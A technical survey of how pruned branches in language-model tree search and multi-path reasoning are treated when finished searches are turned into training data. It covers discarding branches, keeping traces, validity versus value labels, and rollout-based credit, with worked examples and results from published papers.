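# How abandoned branches are credited in tree-search and multi-path reasoning

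## What a pruned branch is and what a label on it can mean

In tree search, a language model starts several lines of reasoning about a problem, scores them as they grow, continues the ones that look best and abandons the others. Most lines end up abandoned. Developers often reuse a finished search as training data, so that the model learns to reason well with less searching, and they must decide how to treat the abandoned lines. They can throw them away, keep them as text for the model to read, give them low scores, or credit them for the possibilities they eliminated. This decision is easiest when somebody knows the right answer, because otherwise the only evidence against a line is often that the search abandoned it.

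A *branch* is one line of reasoning in a search, from the point where it splits off to wherever it stops. The *policy* is the model that proposes reasoning steps, and the *verifier* is a learned model that scores partial or complete reasoning. A *pruned* branch is one that the search stopped extending, for any reason. A *dead* branch is one that cannot lead to a correct solution however long anyone works on it, and a *viable* branch is one that still can. A search can prune a viable branch, but a good deal of training data treats pruning as proof that the branch was dead.

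### Tree-of-thought search

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with a small arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24. The player combines four given numbers, using each once, to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A solution takes three equations, and each equation is one step, or "thought".

At each point in the tree, GPT-4 proposes several possible next equations using the numbers still available. Under a different prompt, the same model rates each resulting position as sure, maybe or impossible to reach 24. It rates each position three times to reduce the effect of inconsistent ratings. A breadth-first search keeps the five best-rated positions at each level and drops the others. This solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 45% when the search kept only one position per level and 4% when GPT-4 wrote out a single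 chain of reasoning.

For small crosswords, the same team used depth-first search. The program keeps filling in the most promising word until the board is full or the verifier rates some remaining clue as one that can no longer be filled. It then returns to the previous position and tries another word. The search stops after at most 100 steps, even if some branches are still unexplored.

### Monte Carlo tree search

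Tree-of-thought search, as Yao and colleagues ran it, rates a position when it appears and acts on that rating, whereas Monte Carlo tree search revises its estimates as results come in. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the Monte Carlo method to Rémi Coulom's work on computer Go. The version for language models has no opponent and looks for a good sequence of steps. The method works in rounds, and *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2022) divides each round into selection, expansion, simulation and backup.

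*Selection* walks down the existing tree from the root, choosing one step at each fork until it reaches the edge of what the search has explored. The usual rule picks the step *a* at position *s* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where *Q* is the average result so far after taking that step, *N(s)* counts visits to the position, *N(s,a)* counts how often the search took that step, and *c* sets the appetite for exploring. Suppose the search has visited a position 16 times, and *c* is 1. One step has 12 visits and an average of 0.5, which gives it a total of about 0.98. Its neighbour has 4 visits and an average of only 0.25, but its total comes to about 1.08, so the search takes the neighbour. Neglect earns a bonus.

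In *expansion*, the policy adds one or more new steps at the edge of the tree. *Simulation* estimates how good a new position is. The policy samples a completion of the partial solution, called a *rollout*, and the result is scored. A trained network can also estimate the value directly, without finishing the solution. *Backup* passes the result up the tree to the earlier steps that led there. The standard version averages it into their *Q* values.

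This selection rule never permanently rules out a step. The search visits a step with a poor average less and less often, but with an unlimited budget the bonus would always bring the search back to it. A pruned branch in Monte Carlo tree search is therefore usually one that had a poor average when the computation ran out.

### From the finished tree to training data

During the search, a score guides where to look next, and a bad score spoils the work on one problem. Wei and colleagues distinguish this temporary use from a lasting one, in which the score becomes a training target. Training on a bad score puts the error into the model's weights, where it affects future problems.

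A finished tree can train both the policy and the verifier. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) first removes every branch that never reached a final answer. It then compares the remaining answers with the known correct one, by matching the text or asking a language model to judge, and trains the policy to imitate the solutions that pass. To train the verifier, it computes target values for positions on or next to a correct path, based on whether a correct answer lies below the position in the tree and how many steps away it is. Both uses require a *checkable outcome*, a final result that someone can test independently of the verifier, such as a known answer or a program that passes its tests.

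Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, run a tree-of-thought search in which the model proposes ten thoughts at each position and rates them itself, and the search keeps the best five. Once the search has settled on a path, each thought on that path is paired with each of its siblings, the other thoughts proposed from the same point. In each of these *preference pairs*, the thought on the path is marked as preferred, and training raises its probability relative to the sibling's. The pairs don't record why a sibling was abandoned, so one that survived the cut at its own level and was dropped two steps later is treated the same as one that the model immediately rated impossible.

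### Reasons for pruning

Chess programs have long pruned moves with alpha–beta search, which abandons a move only after finding a reply that proves the move worse than one already examined. This guarantees that pruning cannot change the program's choice. Searches over reasoning steps can seldom offer that guarantee, and how much we learn when a branch ends depends greatly on how it ended.

Sometimes a check produces a *refutation*, a stated, checkable reason why the branch cannot succeed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives examples of suitable checks: verifying the arithmetic, testing a symbolic solution against its constraints, running a proof checker, and replaying an agent's tool calls. Some verdicts in tree-of-thought search come close to this standard. For example, if the goal is to reach 24 and the numbers left are 1, 2 and 3, the verifier can reject the position because the numbers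 are too small, which a reader can quickly confirm.

A check can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reasoning. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a system that translates each step of a written proof into Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check mathematics. In one example, the attempted proof sets *n* = 1 where it needs an *n* larger than an arbitrary *N*, and the check rightly fails. In another, a step uses the true fact that *x* − *y* divides *xᵐ* − *yᵐ*, but the check fails because the Lean line gives the theorem's name in a form that the installed library does not accept. The system records this as a misapplied theorem, so the step looks refuted, just as the first one does.

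Far more often, a search drops a branch because a sibling scored higher. The search for software tests in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) scores all the expanded paths and keeps the top three. The fourth path may be hopeless or only slightly worse than the third, and it is dropped without anyone having found a fault in it. On an easy problem, where most paths work, this kind of rule must discard good ones.

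Other branches are abandoned because the budget runs out. When the crossword search reaches its hundredth step, some of the proposed words may still be in the queue, ordered by the confidence level the model gave each one when it proposed it. The search never tried these words, so their outcomes are unknown. The outcome is just as unknown for a solution that hits a length limit mid-argument.

Some branches are pruned because they look like duplicates. *Chopping Trees* (2025) converts the text of each sibling step into a vector, groups steps with similar vectors, and keeps only the highest-scoring step in each group. With a small Qwen model on a set of competition problems, this cut the average number of explored positions per problem from 53.3 to 11.5. The paper notes that similar wording does not guarantee the same logic. When the grouping is right, though, the pruned step expresses the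 same idea as the surviving one. If the survivor leads to the answer, a negative label on the pruned step would train the verifier to reject the same idea that the survivor's positive label trains it to accept.

### Validity labels and value labels

Even when the reason for pruning is recorded, a trainer must still decide what the label on a step should measure. A *validity label* records whether the step follows from what came before it, and a *value label* records how likely a correct final answer is from that point. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) use this distinction to sort the training data for step-scoring models. They call the second property utility and stress that neither property implies the other.

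In the Game of 24, a step can be valid but have no value for reaching the answer. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a model writes "4 + 9 = 13". The arithmetic is right, so the step deserves a good validity label, but its value is zero because no combination of the remaining numbers, 10, 13 and 13, makes 24. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, about 60% of GPT-4's single chains had already failed after their first equation, and the paper gives "4 + 9" as an example.

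The labels can also disagree when a solution contains a false step but still reaches the right answer. This can happen because two errors cancel, or because the model guessed the answer and wrote reasoning to fit it. Lee and Hockenmaier report that such cases are easy to find on hard problems, and give a figure of 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions.

Both kinds of model go by the name *process reward model*, as a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) warns, so the name alone does not tell a reader what a low score means. The definitions in use vary quite a lot:

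- *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the context. It labels the whole solution up to that step, so everything after an error counts as wrong too. "4 + 9 = 13" passes.
- *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. "4 + 9 = 13" gets zero.
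- *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) had people label steps as positive, neutral or negative, and a positive step had to be correct and also make progress towards the solution. "4 + 9 = 13" would presumably come out neutral, since it is correct and gets nobody closer.
- The instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) allow a step to count as good even if it heads in the wrong direction, provided the approach is logical. "4 + 9 = 13" could be good.

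The same pruned step can receive a perfect score, a zero, or something in between, and each label is correct under its own definition.

Value labels also depend on which policy finishes the solution. They usually come from rollouts. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a model complete each partial solution eight times. Their "hard" labels counted a step as correct if at least one completion reached the known answer, and their "soft" labels gave it the fraction that did. A dead branch scores zero with any policy, unless further errors happen to produce the right answer. A viable branch may also score zero if the policy is too weak to finish it. If the policy succeeds from some point one time in ten, all eight attempts will fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the hard label will then mark a viable step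 as wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes this error and the opposite one, where a wrong step earns a high reward because the policy corrects the mistake later.

The two kinds of label often disagree in practice. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba also asked a large language model to judge the correctness of every step in the same 860,000 solutions. They kept only the roughly 40% of solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the error. The judge makes mistakes and eight rollouts are a small sample, so the other 60% shouldn't be read as the rate at which validity and value diverge. Still, swapping one labelling method for the other substantially changes the content of the training set.

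Verifiers trained on the two kinds of labels also perform differently. On ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution, the verifier trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5 and the one trained on rollout labels scored 40.1, although both learned from the same solutions. A verifier trained on human labels scored 56.5 with less than a third as much data. The order reversed when the task was to pick the best of eight finished solutions. Rollout labels gave 65.9% accuracy, the judge's labels 65.3% and human labels 64.9%. Those gaps are small, and a majority vote beat all three verifiers with 66.2%. The ProcessBench gaps are larger and fit the definitions, because learning to predict whether a solution will succeed trains a verifier less directly to find errors in the steps so far.

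### Four explanations for one fault

Many searches, unlike the puzzle about 24, have no known answer. Diagnosing a faulty machine is a better running example for them. The fault has four possible explanations, exactly one of which is true. Before any testing, explanation A has a probability of 0.4, B 0.3, C 0.2 and D 0.1.

The search tests A first and refutes it. It then pursues B and adopts it as the answer. The verifier gives C a low score, so the search never expands it. The search gets halfway through D's argument before the budget runs out. A, C and D are the pruned branches, and the usual treatments of the tree handle them as follows.

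| Explanation | Starting probability | Fate in the search | Discarding | Negative labelling | Credit for ruling out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | tested and refuted | dropped | negative | rewarded |
| B | 0.3 | pursued and adopted | kept | positive | none |
| C | 0.2 | scored low, never expanded | dropped | negative | none |
| D | 0.1 | stopped half-way by the budget | dropped | negative | none |

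Discarding the pruned branches leaves a training example in which the model goes straight to B. This omits the test of A, which gave the best reason for turning to B. Keeping the entire search as text would preserve that test, along with the bare mention of C and the unfinished work on D.

Negative labelling marks A, C and D all as negative. Zhang and colleagues' *Chain of Preference Optimization* would form the preference pairs B over A, B over C and B over D. Only A's label rests on a finding. C's label repeats the verifier's low score, which no rollout or test ever examined, and D's label records where the search budget ran out. With validity labels instead, A might score very well, because every step in a sound test of a false explanation can be correct. The finished half of D might also score well.

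If branches are credited for ruling out explanations, only A earns credit. The test removed an explanation that had held 0.4 of the probability, whereas the search dropped C and D without producing any evidence about them. However, this treatment depends heavily on the test being reliable. If A had failed its check for a reason like the misnamed theorem in the proof step, it would be rewarded for an elimination that never took place.

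If we accept the test result, the remaining probabilities rescale to 0.5 for B, about 0.33 for C and about 0.17 for D. If a repair based on B then makes the machine run, this checkable outcome shows that the negative labels on C and D were correct, though by luck. If no one can try the repair and the search found no further evidence for B, there is a 50% chance that the true explanation is C or D and that the training data label it as wrong.

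## Discarding dead ends or keeping them in the training text

The simplest way to handle a pruned branch is to delete it. The developer runs a search, keeps the path that reached the right answer, and trains the policy to write that path when given the problem. The training text is short, nearly all of it is sound, and the developer doesn't have to decide how much credit to give a dead end.

Deleting dead ends from the training text removes examples of recognising a dead position and of going back to try a different step. In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the text shows only the successful path, so the dead position after "4 + 9 = 13" never appears. A policy trained only on successes will still reach dead positions at test time, as GPT-4 often did after its first equation, but it will have learned only to write the next equation.

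The alternative is to write out the whole search as one long string, wrong turns included, and train on that. If *x* is the problem and *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ are the tokens of the search text, training minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Training on the successful path uses the same loss with a shorter text. The loss has no term for right or wrong and gives every token the same weight, so dead ends carry no explicit reward or penalty. But training on the full search makes the policy more likely to write every part of it, including the step into the dead end. The developer hopes that the policy also learns to recognise the failure and turn back.

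### Stream of Search

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) published an early test of this idea in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with a variable target, and gave each problem four input numbers and a target from 10 to 100. They ran twelve hand-written search strategies, all variants of breadth-first and depth-first search, over 500,000 problems and wrote each run out as text.

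Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, print a trace in the same format, with a target of 16 and the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22. The search begins with 96 − 78 = 18 and 22 − 11 = 11, which leaves 18 and 11. It tries 18 − 11, records that 7 does not equal 16, then tries 18 + 11, which also fails. It returns to the position with 11, 18 and 22 and takes a different step. Some lines later it divides 22 by 11, which leaves 18 and 2, and reaches the target with 18 − 2 = 16.

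When a line of arithmetic runs out of numbers without reaching the target, the text shows why it failed, for example because it ended at 7 instead of 16. Gandhi and colleagues used a rule of thumb, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers lies from the target, to decide which positions to explore and which to prune, but they left the scores and the pruning rule out of the text. Only about 57% of the traces reached a solution, although every problem had one, so more than 200,000 traces record a search that either pruned the right path or stopped too soon.

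The team then trained two models of 250 million parameters from scratch, for the same number of updates. One was trained on the optimal path for each of the 500,000 problems, and the other on the full search traces, of which 285,000 contained a solution. On new sets of input numbers, the model trained on traces solved 51.27% of problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on optimal paths, even though its training data had 43% fewer correct solutions. The result was similar for targets that were not in the training data.

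The scoring favours the search model, however. Each model wrote one output per problem, and the output counted as correct if the solution path appeared anywhere in it. The path-trained model's output is a single attempt at three equations, whereas the search model's can run to 4,096 tokens and contain many attempts. If the path-trained model had three attempts, each with an independent 25.73% chance, it would solve about 59% of the problems. The true figure would be lower, because a model that fails a hard problem once will often fail it again, but the number of attempts could still account for a good deal of the gap.

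### The comparison at equal compute

Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal computation. They trained a backtracking model on depth-first search traces and a direct model on the same traces cut down to the successful path. The direct model trained only on the 285,000 Countdown problems that the search had solved, so this time it had no advantage in solved examples. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long trace of between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. The direct model used the same number of arithmetic operations to write many short, independent solutions, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was right.

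They did the same for hard Sudoku boards with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, and tested each pair of models on 200 unseen puzzles. At every compute budget, the direct model did better in Countdown and the backtracking model did better in Sudoku.

| | Countdown | Hard Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the search tree | 3 steps | 50–60 empty cells |
| Puzzles solved by the search that supplied the traces | 57% | 98% |
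| Better at equal compute | direct solutions | backtracking traces |
| Effect of a larger model | helps only the direct model | helps both models |

Part of the explanation is that the backtracking model imitates its teacher, a depth-first search. In Countdown, it tended to make many mistakes on the puzzles where the search had made many. At the largest budget it solved 102 of the 200 puzzles (51%), close to the search's 57%. Enlarging the model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help. The direct model had no search to imitate, and it solved most of its puzzles in fewer than ten samples. In Sudoku, the teacher solved nearly everything, so a larger model could still improve by imitating it.

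The traces are also wordy. Qin and colleagues trained a variant on Countdown traces that skipped the last step of each line of search, guessing that the model could look one step ahead without writing it down. This variant solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, about as many as the direct model. A mixture of 32 search strategies also helped but still fell short of the direct model.

Computation grows faster than trace length, because each new token in a transformer draws on all the tokens before it. By the paper's formula, the 17-million-parameter model needs about 5.3 times as much computation when a trace grows from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, while generating four times as many short samples takes only four times as much.

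However, backtracking lets a model keep the correct part of a solution and revise the rest, which helps more as puzzles get deeper. A Countdown solution has only three steps, so starting again loses little work, but a fresh attempt at a hard Sudoku has to get 50 or 60 cells right. Qin and colleagues tested the effect of depth by chaining two Countdown puzzles together. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model did better. When they made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, the backtracking model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, but the result at 17 million was unclear.

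The two papers therefore disagree less than their main claims suggest. Gandhi and colleagues found that full traces give a better single output, while Qin and colleagues found that, on a shallow puzzle, the same amount of computation gives better results when the model uses it for separate short attempts.

That second finding depends heavily on a perfect checker to pick the right solution out of the samples. When Qin and colleagues replaced the checker with a majority vote, the direct model's Countdown accuracy fell to about what it achieved with a single sample. Countdown puts voting at a disadvantage because one puzzle can have several correct solutions, which split the vote. But a developer who can't check outcomes still can't assume that extra samples will help. A backtracking trace includes its own check, which in Countdown only requires comparing two numbers. Finding out whether explanation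 B really accounts for a faulty machine is much harder, and neither paper covers that kind of problem.

Qin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train both Countdown models further, rewarding correct solutions. The backtracking model went on to solve nearly 70% of the test puzzles at 4,096 tokens, well above the search it had learned from, and its pattern of mistakes became less like that search's. The direct model became much better at its first attempt, solving a little over 40% of puzzles, but its samples grew so alike that drawing more of them helped little. Gandhi and colleagues had similarly found that further training on correctness enabled their search models to solve 36% of previously unsolved problems. Dead ends in the text seem to give this kind of training more behaviour to select from, though selecting again requires knowing which answers are right.

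### Showing a wrong step without teaching it

Training on the whole search teaches the policy to enter dead ends so that it can learn to leave them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, separate the two lessons. Alongside ordinary correct solutions, they train on examples made of a correct partial solution, one wrong step, and a special marker that means "go back". For these examples the loss is

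$$-\log p(\text{partial solution}\mid x)\;-\;\log p(\text{go back}\mid x,\ \text{partial solution},\ \text{wrong step})$$

The training objective omits the term that would make the wrong step more likely, so the policy is not trained to write that step. The step remains in the context as the reason for turning back.

On Countdown, this self-backtracking raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 28.6% to 73.5% on targets that appeared in its training data. Most of the gain came without backtracking. The trained model scored 28.9% when it wrote out its most likely answer, but 66.7% when it sampled eight continuations, discarded those containing the marker, and chose the most probable of the rest. Sampling 32 and allowing one step back added about seven points. The wrong steps had mainly taught the model to act as its own verifier, and a fairly good one. Choosing among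 eight samples with a separate reward model gave only 41.3%.

The way Yang and colleagues made the wrong steps affects what this verifier learned to reject. Only a fifth of those steps came from searches that departed from the correct solution. The other four-fifths were invalid, with false arithmetic or unavailable numbers, which made them easier to spot. To produce the first group, the paper describes stopping a search once its steps no longer match the correct solution. Countdown puzzles can have several solutions, so some of these steps may have been viable, and marking them as wrong would teach the verifier to prune good branches.

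Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, insert correct steps into failed searches. They found that a model trained on search traces solves far more problems when given the start of the answer, reaching 73% with one correct step and 92% with two. But the resulting text looks unlike anything the model would write unaided, and they worried that training on it would damage the model's ability to search. So they let the model search and fail, then replace one of the steps it tried with the correct one, delete everything after that point, and let the model continue from there. The failed attempts before the correction stay in the text, so the correct step reads as if the model found it after a few failures.

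After training on these repaired searches and then with reinforcement learning, the model solved 75% of Countdown problems with familiar targets and 73% with new ones, compared with 65% and 66% for reinforcement learning without the repaired searches. The later version of the paper, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*, renames the method and extends it to repairing code. The method needs a correct solution to each problem before it can repair a search, so it can't help with the faulty machine. *ASTRO* (2025) also trains language models to reflect and backtrack in their written reasoning.

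### When failed text stays in view

Large reasoning models already write long chains of thought in which they try and abandon many approaches. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) measured how these abandoned attempts affect the rest of the chain. They collected 16 chains per question from each of ten models, including DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Qwen 3 models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. They then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each chain into a graph of steps and mark the steps that belonged to failed attempts. The *failed-step fraction* is the share of a chain's steps marked as failed.

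A step counts as "failed" here if the model abandoned it, so a chain can reach a wrong answer with no failed steps if the model never changed course. The fraction of failed steps therefore roughly measures how much of a chain consists of pruned branches, whatever the reason for pruning them.

Hard questions produce both more abandoned attempts and more wrong answers, so Feng and colleagues compared only chains written for the same question. Chains with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct, for all ten models and on both sets of questions. The length of the chain and the share of text spent on reviewing earlier work predicted correctness less consistently. The team also drew 64 answers to each of 30 recent competition problems and, without an answer key, picked the one with the lowest fraction. This beat a random pick by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points. They present the selection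 test as causal evidence, but it shows only that the fraction is a useful predictor, because re-ranking finished chains doesn't change them.

Their editing experiment is much better evidence of cause. The team took 80 chains by DeepSeek R1 and 160 by GPT-oss 120B, all of which had ended in a wrong answer. They cut each chain off just after a failed branch and had the model finish it eight times, then repeated this with the branch deleted and again with a short summary in its place. They ran all three versions separately for the first and last failed branches in each chain.

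| Chain and branch edited | Branch left in | Summary instead | Branch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-oss 120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-oss 120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Deleting the failed branch raised the chance of a correct answer by about 8 to 14 percentage points. Although the model had already left the branch, its text still harmed the later reasoning. Summaries helped less than deletion, but in three of the four rows they recovered at least 80% of the gain. In those rows, most of the damage seems to come from the full text of the failed attempt rather than from knowing that it failed. For GPT-oss's first failed branch, however, the summary recovered less than a fifth of the gain, and the paper doesn't explain why.

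All 240 chains that Feng and colleagues edited had reached wrong answers, and an abandoned branch is more likely than usual to have done harm in such chains. In a chain that ended correctly, a failed attempt might have helped the model find the one that worked. The study also involved no training, so its result concerns only how a finished model responds to failed attempts in its context. A model could learn to backtrack by training on failed attempts and still reason better with fewer of them in its context.

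### Deciding from the path instead of the position

Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, identify a way that training on whole searches can itself produce this kind of dependence on the past. Their main task is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and clauses. Each clause names three conditions, at least one of which must hold. The model picks a variable and a value for it, or decides to backtrack. Ordinary solver code works out the consequences of each choice and flags any contradiction. Before each decision, the code also writes a block of text listing the current assignments, the values still open to each variable and the alternatives already tried. The training text joins all these blocks in order.

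Whether to backtrack should depend only on the latest block. If two searches reach the same partial assignment by different routes, they have the same remaining solutions and the same contradictions. The training loss doesn't enforce this. A search's history often helps predict what the solver did next, so a model can lower its loss by learning patterns in the path that may not hold when another path reaches the same assignment. Phua and colleagues call this *history entanglement*.

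To test for it, they collected pairs of searches that had reached the same state through different histories, and compared the model's most likely next action in each. Across 28,420 pairs from 3-SAT, an ordinary transformer trained on the traces chose the same action only 71% of the time. On a graph-colouring task, it did so in 89% of 458 pairs. Some of these disagreements have nothing to do with backtracking, because an "action" includes the choice of variable. A separate test looked only at the decision to continue or backtrack, and there too the model became substantially worse at telling the two cases apart when the history was removed.

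The ordinary transformer solved 16.5% of the test puzzles when given its full history, but 4.8% when the researchers deleted the earlier blocks and gave it only the problem and the current state. The current state contained all the necessary information, since a small, simple network trained only on features of that state solved 99.2%.

Their remedy changes the *attention mask*, which determines which earlier tokens the transformer can use when processing each token. The usual mask lets each token use everything before it. Under the new mask, called Selective State Attention, a token can use only the problem statement, a few memory slots that the model fills from that statement, and the earlier part of its own block. In the same-state test, the position numbering also restarts with each block, so the length of the history has no effect. Identical states therefore give identical outputs by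 construction, and the test showed 100% agreement.

Decisions can agree without being good, so the solve rate matters more. A model with this mask, trained on the same 5,000 traces with the same loss, solved 93.4% of the puzzles when shown only the current state and 28.9% when the old blocks were left in the input. Phua and colleagues attribute the drop to position numbers higher than any in training, since the mask already blocks the content of the history.

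Milder treatments didn't work. The team tried randomly dropping past blocks during training, keeping only the last three, and blanking out the history, but each of these models solved fewer than 5% of puzzles from the current state alone. But an ordinary transformer reached 93% when they trained it on 100,000 separate states with no history. A developer can therefore get the same result by cutting the traces into single decisions, provided each block restates the full position.

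The models are small, with about 6 million parameters, and each puzzle's whole state fits into a short block. The solver code has also exposed the contradiction by the time the model must respond. Recognising a dead state before any contradiction appears is harder, and the team's attempts to train a verifier for it brought no benefit. This matters because false prunes compound over a long search. The experiment also does not establish that history entanglement explains what Feng and colleagues saw in far larger models writing ordinary prose. Phua and colleagues suggest clearing a language model's context at each decision and rebuilding it from a written summary of the state, but they have not tried it.

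In 3-SAT, deleting the history loses nothing because each block lists the alternatives already tried. For the faulty machine, someone has to write that list as a summary, and the model can continue without the old text only if the summary records why each explanation was dropped. If A, C and D are all marked "tried", C will look as firmly excluded as A even though it was never tested.

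## Low values and negative labels taken from the tree

Developers can score the steps in a dead end, rather than only deleting it or keeping its text, because a finished tree holds the answers that the search found below each step. They turn those answers into a number for each step, or into preference pairs that rank one step above another, and train the policy or the verifier on the result.

The usual number is the average *Q* that already guides Monte Carlo tree search. If *N* rollouts passed through a step and together earned a reward of *W*, then

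$$Q = \frac{W}{N}$$

When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, *Q* is the share of those rollouts that succeeded. A pruned branch can then have any value from 0 to 1, so a branch that failed half the time no longer gets the same value as one that always failed.

### Good steps inside poor branches

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this average for reinforcement learning, which makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely. The policy first generates several complete solutions to a problem, then generates new endings from the tokens where it was most uncertain. The program checks each finished solution against an answer key, and the value *V* of a step is the share of solutions below it in the tree that are correct.

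The credit for a step *s* compares this value with two others:

$$R(s) = \big[V(s) - V(\text{root})\big] + \big[V(s) - V(\text{parent})\big]$$

The first bracket is the *global advantage*, which compares the step with the success rate of the whole tree. The second is the *local advantage*, which compares the step with the position it started from.

In an example tree, four of the eight finished answers are correct. The first step is either X, with three correct answers out of four below it, or Y, with one out of four. Y continues as either Y1, with one correct answer out of two, or Y2, with none out of two.

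| Step | Correct answers below | Value | Global advantage | Local advantage | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Y | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Y1 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Y2 | 0 of 2 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

Y1 has the same success rate as the tree as a whole, so its global advantage is 0. But that rate is double the rate of the position Y1 started from, so its local advantage is positive. If training scored only whole answers against the tree's average, the one success and one failure below Y1 would cancel out. With the local term, a good step inside a poor branch can still earn credit.

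Early steps belong to many answers, so training would count them repeatedly. To offset this, Hou and colleagues divide each step's credit by the square root of the number of answers below it. X then gets 0.25 and Y1 about 0.18.

They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters this way and tested it on six sets of mathematics and coding problems. It averaged 44.5%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning on independent solutions and 36.0% before either kind of training. Removing the local advantage lowered the average by 1.3 points, and removing the square-root correction lowered it by 1.9.

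The largest drop came from training on only 16 of the tree's answers per problem, a change unrelated to the credit formula. The average fell by 3.2 points, to about 41.3%, slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning, which also used 16. Because branches share their opening text, a tree yields 30 answers per problem for roughly the same number of generated tokens that independent sampling uses for 16. Training on answers with a common opening is probably less useful than training on independent ones, so the comparison puts the tree at a slight disadvantage. Even so, much of the improvement may come from having more answers to train on.

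### One failure and sixteen failures

An average says nothing about how many rollouts went into it. One failed rollout gives *Q* = 0, and so do sixteen. To see the difference, suppose that before any rollouts every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* rollouts, the expected success rate is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This gives 1/3 after one failure and 1/18 after sixteen. Even sixteen failures don't prove that a branch can't lead to a correct answer, since a policy that succeeds one time in ten will fail all sixteen attempts about 19% of the time.

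Monte Carlo tree search makes the problem worse because it revisits steps with low average values less often. A viable step whose first rollout fails may not get a second one before the search budget runs out. Some of the lowest values in a finished tree therefore come from the fewest rollouts, and training a verifier on *Q* alone gives them the same weight as values averaged over many rollouts.

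### Branches that stop before an answer

Some pruned branches have no rollouts to average. In the search for the machine's fault, the program never expanded explanation C and stopped halfway through D, so *N* is 0 for both. A developer can leave such branches out of the training data, set their value to zero, or use the verifier's estimate.

Leaving them out adds no false labels, but training then can't correct a mistaken low score. The meaning of zero depends on the scale. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a zero gives C the same value as a branch that failed sixteen times. If they run from −1 to +1, zero is halfway between failure and success. Filling in the verifier's estimate makes its low score for C the target in its next round of training.

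*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from −1 to +1. A correct answer scores +1. A wrong answer scores −1, as does an incomplete solution, even though its outcome is unknown. All earlier steps start at 0. When a round of search finds no correct answer, the program chooses one failed branch and passes its −1 up the tree, shrinking the amount for steps further from the end. Steps that lie only on other failed branches stay at 0.

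Training subtracts the average reward of the tree's endpoints from each step's value, which can turn that 0 into positive credit. On hard problems, where most branches fail, the average is negative. It was about −0.65 in the team's tests on very hard problems. Taken literally, the formulas would then assign a credit of 0 − (−0.65) = +0.65 to a step that no backup had reached. If such a step enters the training data, the policy learns to write it more often, although no result supports it.

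Wu and colleagues also replace the average with a rule that favours success. Failures accumulate only on steps that have never led to a correct answer. The first success overwrites the negative total, and later failures leave the positive value unchanged. For example, two failures at −0.5 each bring a step halfway along its branch to −1, and a correct answer at the same distance then resets it to +0.5. The rule keeps unlucky failures from lowering the value of a viable step, but the value no longer reflects how often the step fails.

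An earlier version of the rule let failures pull a positive value back down to 0. Training with it lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 61.70% to 60.27%. The team then introduced the protective rule and gave every step in a branch the branch's final result, which together brought the average to 61.38%. Giving each step its own value instead raised it to 61.85%. With changes to the normalisation and to the choice of where to search next, the final system reached 62.95%. Ordinary training reached 62.02% with nearly six times as many GPU hours.

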